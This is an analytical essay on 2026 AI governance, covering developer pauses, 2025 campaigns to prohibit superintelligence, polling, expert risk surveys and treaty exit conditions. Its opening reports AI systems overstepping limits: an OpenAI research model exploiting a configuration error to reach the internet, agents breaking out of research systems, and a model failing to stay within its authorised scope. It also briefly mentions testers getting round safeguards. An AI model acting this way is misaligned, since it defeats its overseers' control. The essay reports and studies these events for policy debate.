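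In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

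GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because it had not yet harmed any outsider. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests examined the model's behaviour, not the capabilities that the Critical threshold covers.

### Late triggers or staged safeguards?

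The July breach is the best evidence that the thresholds took effect too late. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, was not involved, so none of the models in the breach had reached the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt. OpenAI had already warned in the framework, under the High level, that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

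A defender of the framework can answer that the threshold was set at the right level and OpenAI applied the rule too narrowly. The High level already calls for safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, but it had not extended its monitoring to every research run in which models used tools. This is a fair defence of the threshold, but it does little to justify letting a company interpret its own rule.

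OpenAI's handling of Astra fits the idea of staged safeguards fairly well. The company acted on suspicion, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and restricted the riskiest functions. It had also strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since February. A staged system is supposed to do most of the work early so that the last step is short, and a delay of only weeks is consistent with that.

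The critique is stronger for AI research than for hacking, probably because progress in research is harder to measure. Anthropic removed its lower AI research threshold while its staff were already arguing about whether a model met it, and it admitted that it recognized an acceleration only after the fact. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a hardened system, but a change in the pace of research becomes visible only over months, and people then have to decide how much of it to credit to AI. A halt triggered by recursive self-improvement would likely face the same problem.

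### What voluntary rules can show about a treaty

The events of 2026 showed that binding rules would be practical in some respects. Developers can stop large training runs quickly, before they are sure that a model is dangerous, and restart them within weeks. Investors may tolerate such delays. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares were up 8% on the day it announced its delay, though they may have risen for other reasons.

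But no developer had to give up its position for long. Each company decided when its own pause would end, and the longest pause with a stated length was six weeks. If ability doubles every four months, as recent measurements suggest, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, a hostile account of his proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It is still unknown what a company would do under a rule that made it lose the lead.

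One of Anthropic's reasons for abandoning its promise, the fear of falling behind, is an argument for a treaty, because a rule that bound every developer would remove that fear. A treaty would not remove the ambiguity, because international inspectors would face the same inconclusive tests. Developers would probably have more reason to avoid declaring that they had reached a threshold, since a declaration would bring a halt they could not end by themselves. A treaty would therefore need someone other than the developer to decide whether a threshold had been reached. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders with access can do this, but also that they may be left with a figure such as 1.97 and disagreement among themselves.

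Legal duties can make companies more candid. Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors, where misleading statements carry legal penalties, that it had met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. But companies may also make weaker commitments under the law than they do voluntarily. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover its legal duties in California and the EU, and kept the practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework. Nathan Calvin, in a complaint listed by Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic's equivalent document is weaker than its scaling policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use.

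A binding rule would also move the decision from companies to officials. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who would have the power to switch it off. Le Pogam also expected large companies to write the rules and shut out smaller ones. The companies' record doesn't show whether either objection is right, because the developer made the decision itself in each of these cases.

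## What did the 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence ask for?

The companies that slowed down in 2026 all meant to carry on afterwards, and their own policies allow them to work towards superintelligence. In the autumn of 2025, several campaigns had asked governments to stop companies from doing so. The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

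In a context paragraph above the demand, the organisers grant that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", but they object to superintelligence, which many leading companies openly aim to build in the coming decade. The dangers they list range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. They also want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, so a politician who privately worried about superintelligence would learn that many others share that worry.

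A month earlier, the organisers of the Global Call had left out the word "extinction" for fear of losing heads of state. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed both the Global Call and the institute's text, which does use the word, so it did not put off everyone they had in mind. She is only one case, though, and the institute kept the word out of the demand itself.

### Who signed

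The signatories were unusually mixed. The scientists included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The Future of Life Institute also recruited the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. By the end of the month the list included eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

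Altman, Amodei and Musk were not among the signatories, Harrison Dupré reported for the news site Futurism, although each had signed one of the 2023 open letters.

The number of signatures rose quickly and then levelled off. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported more than 1,300 at the launch. The Future of Life Institute claimed 15,000 that evening and about 65,000 by the end of October. On 26 July 2026 the statement's own site showed 71,390, so only about 6,000 people had signed in the previous nine months. That total includes 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) thought that petition involved less checking. The institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the same statement in June 2026, and Ekō's 5,000 cannot account for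 the difference. The lower figure is safer to quote because the site breaks it down.

The signatories disagree about whether anybody should ever build superintelligence. Bengio seemed to treat it as a goal when he described what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far", and Moore thinks smarter-than-human machines are completely unnecessary. Russell said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. All of them could sign because the prohibition applies only until superintelligence is shown to be safe. Habryka had predicted trouble for the Global Call once its supporters found they had signed up to different things. The same could happen here, but not soon, since Bengio and Moore want the same law until somebody can show that superintelligence would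 be safe.

### What the polls found

The institute released a poll with the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Another 5% wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible, which the institute treats as support for the status quo.

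The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), are less lopsided. The 64% combines 30% who never want superhuman AI with about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. The firm classed 16% as ambiguous. Another 16% were content for companies to go ahead, either as fast as possible or, for about 11%, through normal business processes. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, counted this 11% and the undecided as opponents when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". It would be fairer to say that opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one.

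Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They then rated reasons for and against developing it, and 66% rated human extinction as a good reason not to. Many had probably never thought about superintelligence before, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just read. In March 2025, YouGov asked a different question and found that 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The two results are compatible, because a person can think extinction is a good reason for caution without expecting it.

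Respondents could also support several policies at once. In the same poll, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe, so at least 37% backed both. These positions are compatible if the regulated development comes after the pause. The answers of people who work in AI are harder to reconcile, because 52% of them supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both. Results like these indicate the direction of public opinion but give little idea of how many people would support a particular law. The question behind the 64% figure was also about whether developers should build superhuman AI, and it did not cover what the United States should do if another country went ahead. In the same poll, 59% thought that competing with other countries was a good reason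 to develop it.

Opposition was 72% among people who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do and 49% among those who did badly. The institute concludes that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. But the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measures awareness of the dangers. And people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than others to want companies to go ahead.

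Independent polls from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that Americans want regulation, but they provide much weaker evidence of support for a ban. In a 2025 survey by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% put speed first, close to the institute's 5%. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted from 7 to 16 October 2025, found that people saw both risks and benefits, much as they had in 2022. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, although more of them were using it.

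The Future of Life Institute's second poll, *New Poll* (2026), gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI, but voters give up nothing by agreeing with that principle, and supporters of red lines and supporters of a ban would presumably both agree.

### The stricter and looser demands

A month before the statement, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Its demand is therefore much broader than the statement's. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman described it to Soares as a binding freeze on "most advanced AI research". Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it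 helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize" (The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*).

Yudkowsky and Soares reject most compromises. According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, they do not offer slower development as an option, and they would close even Safe Superintelligence, a company started by the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever. A post by MIRI (2025) concludes that everyone would most likely still die even if a single international project operated under tight controls and all other advanced development were banned. If that is right, ending the race between companies would not remove the danger, which comes from building superintelligence at all. In MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares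 also advise against merely keeping open the option to halt later, because they doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. Soares still signed the October statement, though Mowshowitz reports that he would have written it differently.

PauseAI's demand is older and the most specific. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or has developers who expect it to outperform GPT-4. Systems built for one task, such as diagnosing cancer from images, would be exempt. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so by 2026 this pause would have stopped every leading laboratory from training its next general model.

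PauseAI now describes its demand more loosely, as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI that a binding treaty would eventually secure. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the pause serves an ultimate goal, which is that nobody builds superintelligent systems until people know how to keep them safe and under control. That goal is close to the October statement. However, PauseAI would stop development well short of superintelligence, blocking many systems that nobody considers superintelligent, while the institute would stop it only at superintelligence, which requires somebody to recognise the last safe step.

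ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators, has strengthened its demand. Its *Campaign Statement* for British politicians calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban. By May 2026 it had 125 supporters in the UK's parliaments, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an online analysis that compares it with other campaigns. ControlAI's later *Campaign Statement*, for lawmakers abroad, calls on governments to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. More than 200,000 people have signed ControlAI's public petition, *Sign our open statement*, but it calls for rules to prevent "dangerous AI models", so the signatures are not evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence in particular.

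| Demand | What it would forbid | From when | Who would impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No date given | Nobody named |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Most advanced AI research, including at companies that specialise in safety | Immediately | Governments, through an international treaty |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately in any willing country | National governments first, then a treaty among all UN members, with a new agency |
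| ControlAI, British statement | Nothing specific; asks for binding regulation | No date given | The UK government |
| ControlAI, later statement | Developing superintelligent AI | Once governments have negotiated it | An international regime with verification |

In 2026, new campaigns asked for less than a prohibition. Team Human, which YouTube creators promote, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" (Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*). An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing advanced AI. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reports that 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed the letter by 6 October, and warns against counting such signatures as support for the prohibition. Staff may find it easier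 to ask for a way to slow down than for a ban on their employer's main project.

### Why forbid the goal

A prohibition on developing superintelligence makes the attempt itself an offence, so unlike a red line on AI behaviour, it applies before any system has copied itself or deceived a regulator. Its drafters also don't need to foresee how a superintelligence might escape control, which helps if Fry is right that it would be a power people "could neither understand nor control".

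Violations of a ban are easier to identify when companies announce their plans. Meta and OpenAI, for example, have said that they intend to build superhuman AI. A law could rely on such statements for a while, but a company can quickly change its public language while its engineers continue the same work.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, applied the argument to the September 2026 proposals for pacing AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If superintelligence is fatal, a company that reaches it two years later still kills everyone. Miotti's claim is too strong, because researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control such systems, and PauseAI's demand depends on the same hope. The conclusion follows only if the researchers would fail or the slowdown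 would be too short to matter.

Banning only superintelligence would also restrict less AI development than a pause. Miotti would let other AI development continue for defence, science and economic competitiveness, whereas PauseAI would halt every new general model above its limit. A narrow ban might therefore attract politicians who want the economic benefits of AI.

Campaigners also value a demand that is simple to state, and the institute's is 30 words long. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs a single clear demand and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes a disagreement about this within AI safety. MIRI believes that the public has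 tired of cautious messages and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case plainly. Its more moderate critics think that a measured approach keeps industry and government willing to talk to them. Alexander observes that each side thinks its own sincere opinion is also better public relations.

A ban on superintelligence is narrow, which is also its main weakness as a safety measure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were nowhere near superintelligent, so the ban would not have applied to them. Regulators would also need to decide which projects count as attempts to build superintelligence. On Mowshowitz's reading of the statement, somebody would have to estimate the chance that a company's next training run would directly create superintelligence, and would face many of the same testing and forecasting problems that cause red lines to trigger late. The ban could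 still be safer than a red line if the company had to show that the chance was small, because the project would then stop if the company couldn't estimate the chance reliably.

### Objections to the statement's form

The most basic objection is that the statement does not make clear what it would ban. The institute's statement describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release uses the looser "most". News organisations then reported three different bans. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely". Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025)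 kept the word "developing" but described a ban lasting until the public "demands" superintelligence, which is more than the strong support that the signatories require.

Miotti's definitions are more concrete, but both refer to a lack of human control. In California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, he describes superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. His September article describes it as swarms of AI systems "which no human can control". If being uncontrollable is part of the definition, a developer who trusts its own controls can claim that it is not building superintelligence, and the dispute is again about whether the controls work.

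The statement also contains no mechanism for carrying out a prohibition. Dean Ball thought any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". According to Mowshowitz, Ball and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, believed a real ban would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, which they considered worse than the danger. Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although Mowshowitz points out that Krishnan does not expect even human-level AI soon.

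Alexander asked Ball why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Another critic, whom Mowshowitz identifies only as Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in this way. That is true of many products, but most of them do not give a country that ignores the ban a decisive military or economic advantage. Ball was right that the hard questions are about enforcement, but he was less convincing in treating one severe form of enforcement as the only one possible.

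The signatories mostly accept that the statement is not a policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, called it "basically common sense" and said that much work remained. He remembered colleagues at OpenAI saying that they had to sell the public on human-level AI, or people would be angry and not let them build it. On this view, showing that many people object is useful before anybody has drafted a law. The Center for AI Safety gives the same defence, reporting that Alexander and others valued statements of consensus because they motivate people to work out the details. Ball accepted that comparing the statement to the campaign to abolish slavery made some sense, though he preferred practical, incremental work.

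This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, and the signature list shows that opposition crosses political and religious lines. The list is much weaker evidence of how many people object, because the signatories selected themselves and 71,390 people worldwide are few compared with the electorate of any large country. The poll is better evidence of how many people object, with the limits described above.

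This answer does not explain why the October statement names no authority, since the signatories could have named a government without settling any technical question. The Global Call addressed governments and set a deadline but named no specific prohibition. The October statement names a prohibition but gives no government a reason to think it should act first. ControlAI has since tried to fill this gap by drafting a bill for the UK Parliament (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*) and circulating another in the US Congress. Its campaign began before the statement, so it might have written both bills anyway.

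## When could a ban on superintelligence be lifted?

Under the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, governments would keep the ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong "buy-in" from the public. The institute did not specify who would judge whether either condition was met, how it would be measured, or what level would be enough.

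The wording "not lifted before" makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so governments could keep the ban even after both are met. "Will be done" means that scientists must predict how developers will behave as well as judge a technique. A scientist who thinks a safe method exists, but doubts that companies racing each other would use it, could not join the consensus.

Governments could also relax a ban in steps. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a compute threshold that the parties raise gradually, with a condition attached to each increase. Scientists may find it easier to agree about the next step than about superintelligence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but no agreement on how likely this was in the future.

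### Would today's experts lift the ban?

Suppose governments agreed to end the ban once 90% of experts put the risk below 1%. The research group AI Impacts conducted the latest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of the risk was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was about 18%. Of 1,489 researchers, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. So at most 49% can have put it below 1%, short of the 90% needed to meet the rule. The table applies that rule and some looser ones to the same answers.

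| Ban ends when | Share who agree | Result | Researchers who would have to change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% put the risk below 1% | At most 49% | Ban stays | At least 610 |
| 90% put it below 10% | 49% | Ban stays | About 610 |
| 90% put it below 25% | 74% | Ban stays | About 240 |
| More than half put it below 10% | 49% | Ban stays | About 15 |
| More than half put it below 25% | 74% | Ban ends | None |

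The choice of level largely determines how long the ban would last. Under the first rule it would last for many years unless opinion changed completely, while under the fourth it could end if 15 people changed their minds. A politician who promised to follow "broad scientific consensus" could defend any of these rules.

The choice of experts matters nearly as much. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and only about a tenth replied. It thinks staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. In response to the charge that people dropped out of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that 95% of those who began it finished. That is a good answer about people who gave up halfway, but not about the nine in ten who never started. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic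 Risks* also objects to how the survey frames its questions.

Other groups give very different numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event before it began, though the audience had chosen to attend and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). If a rule for lifting the ban counted experts who give no estimate as unconvinced,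 the ban could last indefinitely, but if it ignored them, a confident minority might be able to end it.

The survey question is also wrong for this purpose, because it covers "future AI advances" in general and doesn't specify whether a ban is in force. A researcher who expected a ban to work well would give a low figure, and enough low figures would end the ban. Governments would need to ask how likely a catastrophe would be if a named project built superintelligence by a stated method with stated safeguards. Finke suggests something close to this, in which a council of experts compares the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. The sensible rule is to end the agreement when the two chances are about equal. Finke's text states this rule backwards, presumably by mistake.

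### Could scientists know before anybody built one?

Testing alone could not produce the consensus. If trials are independent, a developer needs about 300 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That many trials is routine for a drug or a valve, but the first failure of a superintelligence might prevent any further trials, so the confidence has to come from weaker systems or from theory.

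Evidence from weaker systems can be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get round an AI system's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Scher and colleagues expect worse with superintelligence, because they think much harder problems will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

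Theoretical work might provide better evidence. One research programme that Finke discusses would extract the algorithms a neural network has learned, rewrite them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets safety requirements. Another would explain a model's behaviour completely by listing every concept it uses to produce its answers. Either would be strong evidence, but Finke concedes that many people in the field think provably safe AI is out of reach, and nobody has turned the second programme into a precise test.

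The kind of ban also affects how much scientists can learn while it lasts. The October statement would let developers build and study ever stronger systems short of superintelligence, which would produce better evidence but require working close to the danger. Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, with a limit of 10²⁴ training operations and restrictions on research into better algorithms. This is safer if the limit holds, but researchers would have to get their evidence mostly from models like today's.

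Some people hope to avoid this problem by having AI do the safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more likely to succeed but more dangerous to create. They admit that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. Developers' lack of caution is a fair reason not to rely on the plan, but their ban would forbid the experiment most likely to shorten it.

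### What would count as public buy-in?

The second condition is easier to meet without building anything, because people can consent to a plan. The institute's own poll gives a rough idea of how far off that consent is. About 34% of American adults would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and another 16% are already content for companies to go ahead. If scientists reached a consensus and convinced the first group, support would be about 50%. A further 30% never want it, so support could not pass 70% unless some of them changed their minds.

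Polls from the autumn of 2026 show the same caution. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. These polls don't measure buy-in, because nobody was asked whether they would approve a particular project after scientists had endorsed it. A referendum or a vote in a legislature could test that, but the institute's text requires neither.

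The text also doesn't say whose public has to agree. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Lagos, who can't vote in California. Fear of losing control isn't only American. About 59% of 1,800 Russian adults called it justified in a November 2026 online poll (Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*). But if every country's public had to agree, a single country could keep the ban in place. If a worldwide majority were enough, a few populous countries could outvote everybody else. Finke adds that polling on limits to AI is sparse in most countries. In practice, each government would probably judge whether its own public agreed, and governments that wanted superintelligence would find support sooner.

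### What the draft agreements say about ending

Existing treaties offer drafters little guidance on when a ban should end. Finke examined eight, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found that none lists criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly specify how one dissatisfied state may leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, had no time limit, and the United States left it in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events".

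Scher and colleagues follow that pattern. Their draft would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and only the Executive Council could amend it, by consensus. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force alone. Other countries could recommend changes, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them. The accompanying paper suggests possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored development project, but the draft's articles on revision and duration don't include them.

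A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After leaving, it would still face sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. These threats might not work, and Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

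Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's model is the ozone treaty of 1985, whose parties promised research first and left specific limits for later. Finke's agreement would instead set the limits at the start and the conditions for relaxing them later. Any party could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period would be four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, and members would want time to stay ahead of an outsider.

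It is easy to verify that five years have passed, but elapsed time is a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. A compute threshold also loses its effect over time unless research stops too, because they estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations using today's methods (3⁵ = 243). A fixed limit could therefore stop restraining anybody well before the parties met to discuss lifting it.

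Instead of waiting for a date, the parties could let an international body certify that development was safe. Finke sees two difficulties. First, governments and the body might weigh the dangers differently. One might worry more about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and states might refuse to join if outsiders could overrule them. Second, certification would concentrate power over AI in one institution. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger (TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026)).

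If a safety case were judged against a numerical limit, such as Segerie's one chance in 10,000 a year, assessors would have the more specific task of deciding whether a developer's evidence showed that one system met the limit. This suits the gradual approach, because each step would need its own safety case. Experts would still disagree about whether to accept the figure in the safety case, but unlike in a survey, they would be discussing a particular design and could point to the step in the argument they rejected.

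The simplest design is a ban with no exit conditions, like the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar pair with a temporary pause on large training runs. Such a ban could still be lifted, because Congress can repeal its own laws and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end any treaty if they all consent. But it would give lawmakers and treaty parties no guidance on when to lift it.

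These designs differ most in what happens when the parties cannot agree.

| Way of ending the ban | Who decides | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| The October statement | Nobody named | The ban continues |
| Consensus of the Executive Council (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China at first | The ban continues |
| Certification by an international body | Its experts | Depends on its voting rule |
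| Safety case with a numerical limit | Assessors | The developer must wait |
| Fixed term with renewal (Finke) | The parties | The agreement lapses |
| No exit | All parties, or a legislature | The ban continues |

### Impossible to meet, or too easy?

Critics of the October statement say nobody could ever meet its conditions. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever passed such a test, and concluded that the ban would last more or less for ever. Dean Ball objected to the exit clause, which he summarised as "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who supposed the drafters had added the clause as a compromise to please people like Ball.

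Mowshowitz replies that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that people should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. That is a good answer to Ball's wording, since the statement never uses the word "proven". The reader's historical argument is less persuasive, because no single phone could have killed everybody, so nobody needed a consensus before making the first one. The survey figures are a stronger argument for this side. Opinion moved further from agreement between 2023 and 2024, and a tenth of the experts could block a 90% rule indefinitely. Someone who wanted a permanent ban could support the exit clause and then work to keep that tenth unconvinced.

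Others worry about the reverse, that companies could buy or rush a consensus. Finke expects developers to work hard to satisfy any exit condition, whether or not the danger has passed. A fixed term gives them a date to lobby towards, and lets them prepare to resume at full speed if they expect the agreement to lapse. Employers can also influence their own experts without bribing them. In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, none of the five yes answers remained after the company followed up with the people who gave them.

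Finke considers making the absence of AI incidents a condition for lifting the ban, but points out that someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an incident deliberately.

Careful procedures would help against both kinds of pressure. In the MIT study that IDM describes, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds, reading one another's reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for an employer to check how somebody voted, but it doesn't affect who gets onto the panel. The process also didn't produce agreement, as no risk was among the top three concerns of more than 27% of the experts.

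Asking AI systems would produce agreement much faster than asking human experts, but that agreement would be almost useless as a test for lifting a ban. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. However, the models learned from overlapping texts, which may well have included earlier surveys, and the companies that train them are the ones the ban would restrain.

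Neither worry rules out an exit condition, but reducing one increases the other. Requiring a higher level of expert agreement protects better against purchased opinions but makes it easier for a small minority to veto lifting the ban. Fixing the panel, the question and the required level before any company has a system ready would reduce both dangers, because nobody would yet know which experts or wording would help them.

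### Who has to prove what

The same evidence can lead to opposite results under a red line and under an exit condition for a ban. A red line might stop development once 90% of experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. In the AI Impacts survey 51% did, so development would continue. A ban might end once 90% of experts put the risk below 10%. Only 49% did, so the ban would remain. Development would continue under the red line and stay banned under the exit condition whenever the share of experts who put the risk at 10% or more was between 10% and 90%.

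Replacing a red line with a ban shifts the burden of proof from people who want to stop to people who want to proceed. Each side wants the other to carry it because the evidence is likely to stay mixed for years. Pause advocates defend the ban's default by arguing that governments can lift an unnecessary ban later, but nobody can undo a superintelligence that has escaped control. Opponents can answer that delay also causes permanent losses, such as people who die before AI finds a cure, or a lead that passes to a rival outside the agreement. These losses are real but smaller than extinction, so the argument depends on how likely extinction is, and experts disagree about that.

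Drafters can also shift the burden of proof without renaming the instrument. The Beijing scientists' red lines put it on developers, so uncertainty would stop development, as it would under a ban. When Finke's five-year term expires, the burden falls instead on anyone who still thinks superintelligence is too dangerous, because they must persuade the other governments to renew.

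## Would a ban need global surveillance or drive development underground?

Governments would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence for as long as it lasted, and critics see two dangers in this. Watching computers and researchers closely enough to catch every violator would create a power that somebody could abuse. With less surveillance, development may continue in secret, where nobody checks its safety.

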